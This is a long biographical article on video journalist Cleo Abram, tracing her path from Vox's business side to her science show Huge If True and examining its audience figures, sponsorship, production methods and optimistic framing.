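# Cleo Abram: from Vox video producer to creator of Huge If True

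## Education and the years at Vox

Cleo Abram is an American video journalist who makes *Huge If True*, a YouTube show about science and technology on a channel with roughly nine million subscribers in 2026. Before that, she worked at the American news site Vox, where she started on the business side with no training in journalism or film. There she learned to make a kind of video that several of her colleagues have also taken to their own channels. Most accounts of her years at Vox are based on interviews she gave after leaving, so parts of the story rely on her word.

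### The explainer video

Abram learned to make explainer videos, short documentaries that use narration, charts, animation and expert interviews to teach how one thing works. Vox opened in April 2014, and its founders believed that most news was hard to follow for anyone who had missed the start of the story. They hired Joe Posner, a documentary animator, to find out how video could tell a story from the beginning, as he recalled in Mandhani's *Episode 10* (2023), one of a series of interviews with nonfiction video makers. Two months after the launch, Posner hired Joss Fong, who had just studied science journalism at New York University.

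According to *Why the best journalists on YouTube are all former Vox employees*, a newsletter history of the team, many of their early videos showed Vox's editor-in-chief, Ezra Klein, interviewing a policy expert, with about a minute of animation at the start. For others, Posner or Fong interviewed the writer of an article and edited the answers into a film. Fong disliked this arrangement. The writers' bosses judged them on how many articles they produced, so recording took time away from their main work, and many of the articles had nothing to show on camera. In August 2014, while Posner was on his honeymoon, Fong researched and scripted a three-minute video rebutting a television programme about the megalodon, a giant extinct shark. She brought in a science writer only to read the narration. It became Vox's first viral video, and the company's managers soon let the video team work separately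 from the newsroom.

Posner's main rule was that a story belonged on video only if something in it was distinctly visual, and stock footage under a voiceover did not qualify. Estelle Caswell's 2016 piece on rhyme in rap is a good example. She colour-coded the lyrics and timed them to the music so that viewers could see the rhyme patterns while hearing them. The video has drawn more than 15 million views.

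The other habit was that producers did nearly everything themselves. They pitched, researched, wrote, animated and edited their own stories, and in time narrated them too. Fong conceded that this was perhaps not the cheapest way to make a video, and Posner told Mandhani he was unsure whether it could work at a larger scale. But it trained people to make videos on their own. It also seems to have suited the audience. When the trade publication Press Gazette ranked publishers' YouTube channels in January 2025, Vox came first with an average of 2 million views per video, against 1.3 million for the runner-up.

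Posner also liked to hire people who had little video experience. Phil Edwards moved to video from Vox's writing staff without knowing how to operate a camera, and learned from colleagues and online tutorials. People elsewhere in the company could therefore hope to join the video team, though Abram was further removed from it than Edwards had been.

### Columbia and the business side

Abram graduated from Columbia University in 2015 with a degree in political science. Columbia Journalism School's *Video Journalist Cleo Abram to Deliver Keynote at Documentary and Data Journalism* (2026) adds that in her first year she founded TEDxColumbiaCollege, a student-run conference of short talks that still takes place. She also served as a student member of the University Senate, the university's policy-making body, where she argued for more online education. The student council chose her for the seat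 from a panel's shortlist in February 2013, without a vote by the whole student body. That autumn, the student news site Bwog reported that a senator it named only as Cleo had given up the seat.

Abram did not think of journalism as a career in those years. In *Video content creation and maintaining journalistic integrity*, a podcast episode from the health-technology company Levels, she said she had assumed that other people got paid for that sort of writing. She went into political consulting, then took a job on the business side of Vox to be near people who explained policy for a living. According to the newsletter history, she first worked in the marketing division of Vox Media, the parent company, and then under Andrew Golis, Vox's general manager. Abram usually starts her account with the second job, which was in development and which she dates to about 2016 or 2017.

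Abram's job in development was to find money or partners for ideas that Vox's journalists already had. One of the three projects she names is *Today, Explained*, Vox's first daily podcast, which she helped define and package. Another is Future Perfect, a section of the site about the most effective ways to do good, which needed a grant. The largest was *Explained*, a Netflix documentary series that used the format of Vox's YouTube videos with a bigger budget. All three were team efforts, and she says she helped with pitching and packaging.

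Abram learned how explainer videos are funded before she learned to make one. Vox's YouTube channel earned little beyond its share of advertising revenue, which probably fell well short of what the videos cost, so the Netflix deal mattered to the video team for money as well as prestige. Sales to streaming services became the closest thing the team had to a business model.

By July 2018 Abram had also founded her own newsletter, *The Short Version*, which presented opposing arguments on a current issue.

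### From selling *Explained* to making it

*Explained* came to Netflix in 2018, with television veterans on the staff and members of the Vox video team rotating in for particular episodes. Abram was in neither group, and her involvement ended when the show was sold. Selling it was the high point of her job, but she told Levels that she was happy for only about five minutes before she realized that other people would now make it.

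Abram enrolled in night classes at the School of Visual Arts in New York, where she learned to edit in Premiere and animate in After Effects, the programs Vox's producers used. She practised on nights and weekends. In Mandhani's *Episode 8* (2022), she called the early results terrible. While still officially on the development staff, she helped out on videos for Racked, Vox Media's fashion site, and then began making videos for Vox itself.

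For the second season of *Explained*, Posner and Claire Gordon, who ran the show, asked Vox's video mailing list for episode ideas. Vox would send a shortlist to Netflix, and anyone whose idea Netflix accepted could expect to produce it. Abram was on the mailing list, though she was fairly sure the offer was not meant for her. She spent a weekend writing four pitches, and Netflix accepted one. When Vox's producers later checked who had sent each idea, they found that one of the accepted ideas came from someone who was not a video producer. Posner could have given the episode to an experienced colleague, but he left it with Abram, and it became her first paid job as a producer.

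Abram told Mandhani that the episode was "Diamonds". The story of the email also comes from her, and she has told it in several interviews with the same main points. It fits with what others remember of Vox. Posner has described an open pitching process there, and Mandhani, who once spent three months at the company, recalled meetings in which people could propose anything without feeling foolish.

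Abram then moved fully to the video team. Between series she pitched and produced videos for Vox's YouTube channel, including one on deepfakes, and by her account she pitched every story she made. She picked up a saying from her colleagues that the head and the hands should be as close together as possible, meaning that the person with the idea should also assemble the film. The principle works for a single reporter with a camera as well as for a large crew, which mattered to her later.

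### *Glad You Asked*

Her next series required her to appear on screen, which Vox had mostly avoided until then. The early team had relied on narration and graphics partly to set itself apart from competitors who put reporters in front of the camera. Fong said in Mandhani's *Episode 1* (2022) that after *Explained*, other platforms asked for a different show with the same sensibility. Vox proposed a series in which viewers would follow a group of explainer journalists as they worked through a question. YouTube Originals, YouTube's commissioning arm, paid for it.

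YouTube's funding gave it a say over the subjects. Vox had planned to base each episode on a question from a particular viewer and collected a large number of them, but the idea did not get through YouTube's approval process. The show kept the title *Glad You Asked*, although Fong admitted that no one had asked. BroadwayWorld's publicity piece *YouTube Releases Trailer for Part Two of GLAD YOU ASKED* (2019), however, described the episodes as answers to some of the most searched questions on YouTube. It named the hosts as Abram, Fong, Christophe Haubursin and Alex Clark.

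The first season had ten episodes in two blocks, which Tubefilter (2019) likened to how television networks schedule series. TV Tango's *Glad You Asked* lists five weekly episodes from 8 October 2019 and five more from 8 January 2020, with each full block available immediately to paying subscribers. The second season focused on racial justice. It had five hosts and covered subjects such as unequal schooling and race in artificial intelligence. Doby (2021) announced it as a weekly series, but YouTube released an episode a day from 30 March to 3 April 2021. Another five episodes, on health and social issues, began on 28 July, as Doby reported in *YouTube Originals Announces Next Installment of Vox and Vox Media Studios' Series* (2021).

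Episodes of *Glad You Asked* had no fixed template, but Fong usually included one or two field shoots, an inventive studio scene and perhaps an expert interview. The team also tried to turn data into something the hosts could physically walk through. The show left more room for pauses and feeling than the fact-packed *Explained*, in the hope that each episode would contain one moment viewers remembered.

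In the first season, Abram and Fong worked together on an episode about beauty culture. Abram also had her own episode on implicit bias, the attitudes people hold without being aware of them. It is very probably "How racist am I?", which opened the second season according to Black Film and TV's *YouTube Originals Launches Season Two of "Glad You Asked"*. Abram told viewers about her own background, then asked her fellow hosts to confess on camera to times they had shown bias. Fong remembered shaking during the shoot because none of them knew how an audience would react.

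Fong defended this approach by arguing that a reporter who says where she comes from is more honest than one who pretends to have no standpoint. But she worried that the host might become a crutch, as she thought had happened in television news, and she was unsure how much viewers cared about the presenters compared with the story. The team could not tell from the viewing figures what the audience had chosen for itself, because YouTube promoted its own commissions so heavily. Abram later told Mandhani that she liked being on camera when it let viewers follow her curiosity, but tried not to use her face to fill a gap in a script that lacked a good picture.

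Profiles of Abram often mention an Emmy nomination from this period, a 2020 Daytime Emmy nomination for Outstanding Educational or Informational Series. TV Guide's page for *Glad You Asked* lists that nomination and another in the same category in 2021. Neither led to a win, and because the category is for programmes, both nominations belong to the series and its whole team.

### *Answered* and TikTok

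In 2020 Abram also hosted *Answered*, a daily explainer on Quibi, a video service for phones that closed within the year. Columbia Journalism School calls it Vox's first daily show, but it was more precisely the first daily video show, since Vox already had a daily podcast, *Today, Explained*. The daily pace was a sharp change for a team used to spending weeks or months on a subject. Posner later described the show as short-lived but said he would be eager to try a daily explainer again.

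Quibi showed each episode in both horizontal and vertical versions, so Abram already had vertical footage that fit TikTok. In mid-2020 she began posting there to promote *Answered*. She would take about 30 seconds from an episode of about seven minutes and talk about it. The clips did well, and she learned from the comments what viewers thought of the subjects. She gradually concluded that videos made for TikTok did better than those advertising another programme. She kept posting after the show ended.

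Abram told Levels that "we launched" Vox's TikTok account, and her interviewer, Ben Grynol, credited her with helping it start and grow, but neither said what she did or who else worked on it. She kept her personal account when she left Vox in January 2022 to start *Huge If True*. By then it was approaching a million followers.

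## Leaving Vox and building an independent channel

Abram launched her channel in January 2022 with a video called "Why I Left Vox". She already had a show in mind, a series of explainers about new technologies and how they might improve the world. In *5 huge if true moments for Cleo Abram*, an interview on YouTube's official blog, she said she had considered pitching it to a streaming service or developing it inside a media company. She decided against both because she cared most about creative control and the chance to experiment.

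Abram had learned at Vox that Netflix had the final say over episodes of *Explained* and YouTube over the plan for *Glad You Asked*. On her own channel, she could choose a subject without a commissioner's approval.

### Ownership and control

Abram wanted to own the show as well as direct it. "I wanted it to be mine," she told Mandhani in October 2022. She thought journalists were gaining bargaining power because audiences respond more warmly to a person than to a company, and she looked forward to seeing pay, benefits and ownership renegotiated as a result. She considers most media companies poorly equipped to offer full ownership of a show together with a salary and healthcare, according to Summify's *How Cleo Abram Dominated YouTube in Under 1 Year*, a machine-made summary of her interview with Colin and Samir, who host a YouTube show about online creators. The summary's wording is blunter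 and may not be hers, but the point is close to what she told Mandhani.

Others at Vox were reaching similar conclusions. Liz Kelly Nelson, a former vice president there, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that she had held one exit interview after another with journalists leaving for Substack and YouTube. She agreed with their reasons and soon left too.

YouTube, which makes money when journalists bring their shows to it, makes the same case for going independent. *Cleo Abram & Amjad Hanif's hot takes on AI*, its write-up of a conversation between Abram and one of the company's executives, presents ownership of one's work as a powerful motive for creators. Abram may own her show, but she still relies on YouTube to distribute it and share advertising revenue on terms YouTube sets.

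Abram cites an early episode about artificial wombs, which combined the science with her personal experience, as an example of her creative control. She told YouTube that a larger media company would not necessarily have let her tell the story that way. She may have had some of this freedom before going independent, since she had already talked about her own background on camera in *Glad You Asked*.

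Independence also changed how Abram handles mistakes. Vox had a formal corrections policy, which she admired. On her own channel, she told Levels, when a viewer spots an error, she pins the comment to the top of the page and issues a correction in the video. By late 2022 she had made several small corrections. She found it a relief to tell viewers that she was a journalist reporting what she had read, not an expert. But this approach depends on a knowledgeable viewer noticing the error and on Abram agreeing that it is one.

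She had been a salaried employee for her whole career and had never run a business. She also expected to be lonely without her colleagues, but told Mandhani that independent work was more collaborative than she had thought.

### The audience, and how to count it

Abram hoped to reach 100,000 YouTube subscribers by the end of her first year, and reached that number within three months. The channel passed 1 million in mid-2023, as Doyle and Graber-Lipperman reported in *Huge if True* (2023), an article in a newsletter for online creators.

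The table below continues the series for the YouTube channel alone. The June 2025 figure comes from Semafor's media podcast *Mixed Signals* (2025), and the December 2025 figure comes from Adler's *YouTube Creator Cleo Abram Signs With UTA For Representation*. The July 2026 figures come from OutlierKit's *Cleo Abram YouTube channel analysis*, which uses public YouTube data.

| Date | Subscribers | Lifetime views | Views per subscriber |
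| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 2.19 million | 324 million | 148 |
| June 2025 | nearly 6 million | | |
| December 2025 | about 7 million | | |
| July 2026 | 8.3 million | 2.9 billion | 349 |
| Late November 2026 | 9.09 million | 3.40 billion | 374 |

Between February 2024 and November 2026, subscribers grew about fourfold and views more than tenfold. An account can subscribe only once, but every play adds to the view count, including plays by people who don't subscribe.

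Most of the channel's recent views come from Shorts, YouTube's vertical clips of up to three minutes. According to SocialPruf's *Cleo Abram (@cleoabram) YouTube Stats & Analytics*, Abram's 239 uploads in the 12 months to November 2026 drew 1.05 billion views. Very few were full episodes; Social Discovery's *Cleo Abram* puts her pace at one long video every 37 days, or about ten a year. The channel's most-watched long video had 12.0 million views in July 2026, according to OutlierKit. Ten videos with that many views would total 120 million, about 11% of the year's views.

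SocialPruf's list of the year's 20 most-watched uploads fits this estimate. Only one, "What's Hidden Under Antarctica?", matches a title in Social Discovery's list of long videos, which runs to May 2026. The top entry, "What If The Earth Was Flat?", has 31.3 million views. Abram also posted about 20 videos a month that year, up from an average of about 11 between the channel's launch and July 2026.

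A change in how YouTube counts views also raised the figures. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts or replays. Before that, someone had to watch for a minimum number of seconds, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes Shorts View Counts, No Change To Monetization*. The timing of the channel's growth suggests that the change mattered. *Inside Cleo Abram's YouTube success*, an undated article from the software company Async, reports almost 6 million subscribers and over 1 billion views, so it probably dates from around the middle of 2025. If so, views and subscribers had each roughly tripled since February 2024, and most of the difference in their growth came later, under the new rule.

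That is weak evidence, because "over 1 billion" is a loose figure and the number of clips was also growing. YouTube still counts views by the old method, as "engaged views", but shows them only in the channel owner's analytics, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects. In April 2026, YouTube also began adding views of image posts in the Shorts feed to channel totals.

Full episodes have a smaller audience. OutlierKit's figures imply a median of about 1.9 million views for recent episodes. That is close to the average of 2 million per video that put Vox first in Press Gazette's 2025 ranking, although a median and an average are not strictly comparable. Abram's two videos from Antarctica did much better, with more than 6 million views each, according to Patton's *Why Science and Education Videos Are Thriving on YouTube* (2026).

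Totals across platforms are larger and harder to interpret, because they count a person who follows her in three places three times. Adler reported a combined 11 million followers and 3 billion lifetime views in December 2025. CreatorDB's *Cleo-Abram* (2026) listed 9.13 million subscribers on YouTube, 3.28 million followers on Instagram and 2.6 million on TikTok on 1 December 2026, a total of about 15 million. In October 2022 her TikTok audience was much larger than her YouTube audience, and she said it was mostly female while her YouTube audience was mostly male.

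In 2023 the Streamy Awards, which honour online video, nominated Abram for a collaboration with Marques Brownlee, the technology reviewer known as MKBHD. That October, the technology site MakeUseOf named her channel one of the eight best for explainer videos.

### Who pays for the show

Abram told Levels in late 2022 that "the business model is sponsorships", meaning companies pay for a message inside an episode or a clip. She waited until the show was established to take sponsors for her YouTube videos, and for a while sponsored TikTok videos helped fund it. By October 2022 sponsorship was bringing in more than the show cost to make, when her aim for the first year had been only to cover the costs. She did not tell Mandhani whether those costs included a salary for herself.

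Relying on sponsorship favours a steady flow of episodes. Abram told Levels that if she worked for six months and then released six episodes together, as a streaming service might, her sponsorship income would arrive in lump sums. She would also have fewer chances to learn from one video before making the next.

In 2022 she offered no paid subscriptions. She liked the idea of a community around the show but did not want to charge viewers until she knew what she would give them in return.

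CreatorDB's list of Abram's sponsors includes the financial technology company Mercury, the audiobook service Audible, the phone accessory maker RhinoShield and Saily, which sells mobile data plans for travellers. It also includes Adidas, for Instagram posts in 2026. According to Summify, Abram also gives paid talks, handled by an agency she signed with before leaving Vox.

YouTube also shares advertising revenue with channels that meet its requirements. It still pays for Shorts based on engaged views, so the 2025 change in how it counts views raised Abram's public totals without directly raising her income. This makes it hard to estimate the channel's earnings from a billion views of short clips.

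Abram has published no revenue figures, and no outside investment in her company is publicly known. OutlierKit estimates income of $96,000 to $533,000 a month, including sponsorship, and values the channel at $1.7 million to $22.4 million. It bases these figures on public data and comparable channels, and describes its confidence in the valuation as low. The ranges are too wide to show whether the company is modestly or very profitable.

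### Formula E and the United Talent Agency

The racing team McLaren announced Abram as a one-off guest driver at Evo Sessions, an event in Miami on 5 and 6 March 2025 at which 11 actors, athletes and online creators each drove for a team from Formula E, the electric racing championship. McLaren also said it would host its own eight-part series following Abram from her preparation to her laps on the track. Some profiles instead say that Formula E sponsored her in 2025 to produce documentaries called *Evo Sessions*.

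Motorsport.com's *How Formula E is counting on content creators to attract new fans* describes the event as an attempt to bring in millions of new viewers through the guests' social media accounts. Abram was thus helping to promote someone else's project rather than producing an independent film about racing. Any payment she received is not public.

In December 2025 Abram signed with the United Talent Agency (UTA), a large Hollywood agency. *The Hollywood Reporter* broke the news, and Adler's summary of its story describes a plan to expand HUGE, the media company Abram founded after leaving Vox. UTA would work on brand partnerships, new programmes and syndication (licensing existing work to other outlets), and look for opportunities in original content, events and consumer products. If these plans succeed, the company will depend less on sponsor messages in its YouTube episodes.

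By then, Abram was already working with the television company NBCUniversal. It and YouTube had chosen her as one of the creators to cover the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy and the American team trials beforehand. She had left Vox partly to avoid making *Huge If True* for a larger company, but she still takes other work from such companies.

### A small team

Abram did much of the early work herself, with help from Whitney Theis, a designer and animator, and several editors. For one early shoot she went alone with a camera to Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre near Chicago. A viewer later praised the intimate, behind-the-scenes feel of her first shoots. Abram told Levels that they looked that way because she could not afford to hire a camera operator. She came to like the effect, and afterwards decided for each shoot whether a more polished look was worth the money.

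By about mid-2024, according to a machine summary from Summify, four people made the show: Abram, a science producer, an editor, and an animator who was also lead producer. PulseAugur's *Former Vox Producer's YouTube Science Show Garners 2.8 Billion Views*, an automated summary of a 2026 *Forbes* profile by Ian Shepherd, puts the staff at seven, which may or may not include Abram.

In late 2022 Abram was making about one long video a month and told Levels she was building a team so she could work faster. Judging by Social Discovery's figure of one every 37 days, she has not released long videos more often since then. But they are longer, averaging 28 minutes, when in 2022 she thought her maximum would likely be 15 to 20. The larger team also supports far more short clips.

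### Whether sponsors influence the subjects

Large news organisations usually have different people sell advertising and report stories, but Abram's company is too small for much separation. Her channel's public description, which Gondola's *Cleo Abram* reproduces, invites companies to get in touch about sponsoring an episode. This raises the concern that sponsors could affect which subjects she covers or how she presents them.

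Sponsors' products are sometimes related to the subject of a video. The description of her interview with the biochemist Jennifer Doudna about gene editing, reproduced by LunarCrush, includes a promotional link for WHOOP, a maker of wearable health trackers. Summify mentions a sponsored clip in which Abram built a Lego set based on NASA's Artemis rocket. Gondola lists Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and an influencer-marketing agency in the credits of her 20 January 2026 episode. The credit suggests a commercial arrangement but does not show that Microsoft had any say in the episode. Microsoft has a direct interest in how the public sees AI, which Abram often covers, but there is no publicly known case of a sponsor choosing one of her subjects or changing a script.

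According to Summify, Abram marks all sponsored content, expresses only opinions she holds and refuses to endorse things she has not properly researched. These rules protect viewers from hidden or insincere advertising, but do less to prevent a gradual drift towards subjects that companies like to be associated with, which could happen without any sponsor asking.

An optimistic show about technology appeals to technology companies as a place to advertise. Abram chose the optimistic approach before she took sponsors for her YouTube videos, so sponsorship does not explain its origin, although it could make switching to a more critical approach costly. Viewers can see which company sponsored an episode, but not which offers Abram turned down or whether the sponsor had already signed up when she chose the subject.

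## How an episode is made and what optimism means in it

Abram told YouTube that she put four constraints on *Huge If True* when she set it up. Each episode has to go deep into a technology or scientific achievement that she thinks will matter. It has to explain how the subject works and how it might play out. It has to be "genuinely optimistic". The subject also has to be inherently visual, or she won't make the video.

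Abram took the requirement for a visual subject from Posner's old rule at Vox and added the optimism herself. In February 2026 she told Trevor Noah, the former host of *The Daily Show*, on his podcast *What Now? with Trevor Noah* that an episode must be a good explainer, optimistic and visually stunning. She no longer listed future importance as a separate test, but it remains part of what she calls the show's mission. She was then working on an episode about curling, because a curling stone drifts the opposite way from most spinning objects that slide, and physicists have argued for a century about why. She connected this to the future by saying that explorers will need to understand friction on ice to drill into frozen worlds, a link so loose that almost any scientific subject would qualify.

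The constraints also keep her from chasing views. She told Noah that if an idea fails one of them, it doesn't belong on the show, and that her team and audience now notice when something is out of place.

"Huge if true" is an internet phrase, often sarcastic, for a claim that would matter a great deal if it were right. Abram puts an asterisk after "Huge", and told Levels that the asterisk was a big part of the show. Advertisers use an asterisk to show that conditions apply, and here the condition is "if true". Her standard description of the show includes the same condition in a question: "If this works, what could go right?"

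### From reading to the final edit

Abram starts an episode by reading a couple of books. She told Mandhani that she reads until she finds the key visual, which might be a chart, a diagram, archive footage or a demonstration, and then builds the story around it. For the episode on artificial wombs, the key visual was a timeline.

Next she interviews experts on background, which helps her choose the person to interview on camera. In 2022 most episodes had one or two recorded interviews. Some had none, because she thought the story was simple enough to tell without an expert. She recorded some interviews remotely and others on field shoots, then searched the transcripts for the passages she wanted.

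She writes the script only after that, in three columns she calls "ears, eyes, sources": what the viewer will hear, what will be on screen at that moment, and where the information comes from. According to Summify, she fills in all three for every sentence. This lets her see at a glance which sentences lack a picture or a source. The layout is less useful for judging whether the script as a whole gives a fair account.

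Once the script is finished, Abram films any remaining pieces to camera, and animation and editing follow. Abram and Theis, the show's first animator, chose backgrounds of dark brown, green and blue. They wanted to avoid the grey, black and neon of most technology shows, which Abram associates with the film *Tron* and a slightly dystopian view of the future. The design may therefore give viewers a hopeful impression before they hear any evidence.

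According to Summify, the show's science producer does much of the scientific research, writes short videos and checks facts. This gives Abram a second person to check the work, but not an independent one like a large magazine's fact-checker, who has no part in the reporting.

### One body of research, many videos

Abram compares her research to a brick wall. She told Levels that creators who want to publish more tend to build a separate small wall for each video, and every wall gets weaker. She prefers to build one large wall of books, interviews and footage and then stack several videos on top. A chart from a long script can become a short video almost unchanged because the research is already done.

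Abram tried posting pieces cut from her long videos, but reformatted introductions and clips telling people to watch the full episode did much worse on TikTok than 60 seconds on a single point. So she turned her 20-minute video on artificial wombs into five to ten TikToks, reusing the animations and archive material but re-recording her own parts on her phone. She also turned the same research into a Twitter thread with screenshots.

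This takes more planning before a shoot, since she has to decide which moments to film on her phone and which on the main camera. She can also start with a short video, such as a quick TikTok about a new telescope, after some basic fact-checking. If people are interested, she adds interviews and animation until she has enough for a full episode. The short version gets less research than the episode, which matters because the channel gets most of its views from short clips.

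### Under the Antarctic ice

Abram's two Antarctica videos from 2026, which have more than 6 million views each, both run less than 20 minutes, according to Patton. The first, *What's Hidden Under Antarctica?*, is about Lake Vostok, which is roughly the size of Lake Ontario and lies under nearly 4,000 metres of ice. At the end, Abram announces an episode on the ozone layer.

The key visual is an animated drill that descends through snow, then firn (the spongy stage between snow and ice), then ice that fell as snow during the Renaissance, the Roman Empire and ancient Egypt. Abram cuts between the animation and footage of her own trip, where she climbs down into a crevasse, drills an ice core by hand and holds it up to the light to show the trapped air bubbles. The biologist Steven Chown, who led the trip, explains firn, and two specialists in the lakes, John Priscu and Helen Fricker, describe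 how researchers found and studied them.

Failures take up much of the story. A Russian team reached Lake Vostok through a hole full of kerosene, and the new bacteria reported in the headlines looked suspiciously like bacteria that live in kerosene. A British team ran out of fuel before it reached another lake. An American team, drilling with filtered hot water, reached Lake Whillans and found a community of microbes living without sunlight. Abram's optimism leaves room for failed work, at least when someone else succeeded later.

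Still, Abram answers a slightly different question from the one she opens with. She first asks whether anything has been evolving in Lake Vostok, which has been cut off from the world for 15 million years. The life she reports came from Lake Whillans, which fills and drains and has not been sealed off for anywhere near that long. She explains that some Antarctic lakes are sealed and others are active, but does not mention the difference again when she announces the discovery.

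She then turns to Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, where one of her experts says there is "definitely" life. The Antarctic microbes are weak evidence for that because they descend from life that already existed on Earth. They show that organisms can survive in dark water under ice, but not that life would begin there.

The trip was part of Science Week, run by the White Desert Foundation, which supports research in Antarctica. Abram thanks its guides in the video's description but does not say who paid for her place. Halfway through the video, she asks Mico, the animated character of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, why life might be found under white rocks. She says talking to it helps her work out what interests her before she researches further. The exchange lasts about 40 seconds and looks like a sponsor's message.

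### What Abram means by optimism

In the year before she started the show, Abram read a lot of technology and climate journalism and watched a lot of science fiction. She told Levels that nearly all of it showed futures worse than the present, although the previous century had greatly reduced human suffering. She did not think the journalism was wrong. She said she supported investigations into the abuses of technology and wanted hopeful work alongside them as part of "a full meal".

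In her channel description, Abram calls the show an antidote to doom and gloom. In 2026 she told Noah that knee-jerk pessimism does harm. Her favourite example is a *New York Times* article of 9 October 1903, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which suggested that human flight might take millions of years. The Wright brothers flew that December. The story is a good warning against confident dismissal, but one famous mistake is little evidence of how often pessimists are wrong.

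She also argues that pessimism ends conversations too early. People who insist that aeroplanes won't work can talk about that for only five minutes. If they assume for the sake of argument that aeroplanes will work, they can go on to discuss global trade, families living far apart, carbon emissions and the effects of tourism. Optimism in this sense is a starting assumption that can lead to a discussion of harms as easily as benefits.

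But Abram also hopes to persuade people that the future can be better, which involves three separate claims. The first is that a good outcome is possible, and a working prototype can be strong evidence for that. The second is that the outcome is likely, which requires evidence about cost, timing and rival technologies. The third is a claim about her viewers: she believes that people who see a hopeful future are more likely to help build it. An episode can make a strong case for the first claim without establishing the other two.

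### Electric planes

In *Why Aren't Planes Electric Yet?* (2022), Abram visited Beta, an American company that makes electric aircraft. She had expected heavy batteries to make such aircraft nearly useless. She came away convinced that electric planes were "already here", though as small aircraft that looked nothing like airliners.

The episode makes a good case that electric flight is possible, since Beta had planes that flew. Its chances of changing aviation depend on the kind of plane. While working on the episode, Abram told Levels that large electric passenger jets were very unlikely within about 20 years. She expected progress with small cargo and passenger planes and hoped they could replace many short flights, but she didn't estimate how many or how soon.

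The episode's published notes show how much depends on the choice of figures. They compare the energy in aviation fuel with the energy in lithium-ion batteries:

| Fuel's advantage over batteries | 2010 | 2020 | Source given for the battery figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By volume | about 100 times | about 20 times | US Department of Energy |
| By weight | about 50 times | about 34 times | Beta |

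In ten years, the energy batteries can store rose about fivefold by volume but only about 50% by weight, which is usually the harder limit for an aircraft. Both comparisons may be accurate, but a presenter who used only the first would leave viewers far more hopeful. The weight figures also come from a company that sells electric planes. The notes mistakenly give 250 watt-hours per kilogram for both years, but use 370 in the calculation for 2020.

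The comments offer only hints about whether the video helped anyone build anything. A paramedic suggested using the aircraft as air ambulances, and someone already in the industry was glad of the publicity. Many others just said the video made them feel hopeful. Some were unconvinced. One argued that cars or trains would make more sense over short distances, and a self-described aerospace engineer doubted that anyone could make vertical-takeoff aircraft quiet enough.

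The German broadcaster DW also made a film about electric planes, *Why electric planes may never go big* (Rajagopal, 2024). Rajagopal flew in one, which Abram had tried and failed to arrange, and was charmed by it. But she warns early on that it is easy to get caught up in the hype and, according to DW's subtitles, adds that electric planes have "never really worked at scale". The two films differ more over what viewers should expect from electric planes than over whether they can fly.

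In October 2026, Beta announced that it had completed 14 all-electric flights across Florida under a federal pilot programme. This supports Abram's view that small electric aircraft were worth taking seriously, but a pilot programme is still far from routine service.

### When accurate facts mislead

The main objection to optimistic coverage is that it can mislead even if every fact is right. Viewers see the subjects that passed Abram's test but not the ones she rejected, so someone who watched only *Huge If True* could reasonably conclude that most new technologies turn out well.

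"I can tell you a false story with a list of accurate facts," Abram told Levels, explaining that a presenter can imply a cause without stating one. When a video leaves her feeling too satisfied, or fits her view of the world too neatly, she checks its sources. By that test, the many viewers who finish her episodes feeling hopeful should check her sources too.

Her episode on voting by phone shows how the rule affects an ending. Abram began by thinking it was a good idea, then interviewed encryption experts, including some who strongly opposed it. They pointed out that banks accept some online fraud, which an election cannot do. A hostile government might not need to change votes, since slowing the login in the right districts could keep enough people from voting. Abram included these objections and still concluded that the effort was worthwhile because capable people were working on the problem.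 She may be right, but she also told Levels that she tries to begin without preconceptions, which is hard to do fully when the episode has to end on a hopeful note.

Her best defence is that the show is meant to be only part of what people watch. That argument was more persuasive when the show was small. She now wants it to be enormous, and she can't control whether her viewers also follow investigative reporting. Noah's co-host, Eugene, suggested that a healthy amount of pessimism can also spur people to act, as when a pupil sets out to prove a discouraging teacher wrong. Abram replied that such people needed optimism to push back.

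Abram tells viewers that she is not an expert and asks the questions they might ask. This is honest about her knowledge of physics or aviation, but she is still responsible for choosing the subject, the experts and the ending. Her corrections also mostly deal with individual facts rather than these choices. She pins viewers' comments and uses a YouTube feature that attaches a correction to a particular moment in a video. She told Noah that she had used the feature for faulty metric conversions, and that one episode had put a cave in the wrong country.

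According to Abram, no episode has yet been wrong in its main point, and she would issue a much bigger correction if one were. Noah worried that the public can hold an institution such as the BBC to account more easily than an independent creator. Abram agreed that creators with larger audiences than many media companies need to take responsibility for what they publish, but she did not propose any outside check.

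## How the channel came to cover artificial intelligence

Before Abram covered AI as a source of hope, she covered its harms. Her Vox story *The most urgent threat of deepfakes isn’t politics. It’s porn*, dated 8 June 2020, was about videos in which software puts one person's face on another person's body. Abram argued that deepfake porn was already doing more urgent damage than the faked statements by politicians that many people feared at the time.

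Abram began with the actress Kristen Bell, whose husband told her that someone had put her face into pornographic videos. Her next example was Noelle Martin, a law graduate in Perth, Australia, who was not a celebrity. Someone had edited photos Martin shared on social media into nude images and later made deepfake videos of her. Bell told Vox that she had not consented and that labelling a video as fake would not make it acceptable, according to CinemaBlend's *How Kristen Bell Feels About The Pornographic Deepfakes Of Her Living Online*. When Abram later raised fake video with technology executives, they talked mostly about how viewers could tell what was real, which would not have addressed Bell's objection about consent.

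### Image generators and artists

In an early AI episode of *Huge If True*, Abram asked whether artists should fear image generators. Video Highlight's *The REAL Fight Over AI Art* reproduces her description of the video, in which she says she got access to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 a few weeks earlier. She also mentions Stable Diffusion, a rival released in August 2022, so the episode probably dates from that summer or autumn.

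Abram had been trading AI-generated pictures with Justin, a designer and animator on her show, and noticed that his were much better. She suspected that AI was giving her new skills but giving him "superpowers". To test this, they each spent 30 minutes making a picture of the New York skyline without AI, then made another with it. About 3,000 people voted on the pictures. Justin's AI picture came first, followed by his ordinary one, Abram's AI picture, and her ordinary one.

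DALL-E 2 didn't make up for Justin's advantage in training, since his work without AI beat Abram's with it. But the vote can't show that he gained more from AI than she did, because each of them moved up one place with it and a ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps. The test also involved only two people and one subject.

In the first round both of them made collages from existing images. Aditya Ramesh, an OpenAI researcher who worked on DALL-E 2, explained why an image generator does not work this way, although many people assume it does. TubeGraph's machine summary of the episode describes two steps. A model called CLIP, trained on images and captions from the internet, turns the user's words into a conception of what the picture should contain. A second component, unCLIP, combines that conception with the user's words and random noise to produce new images. The system retains information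 about style and colour from its training images but does not copy any single one.

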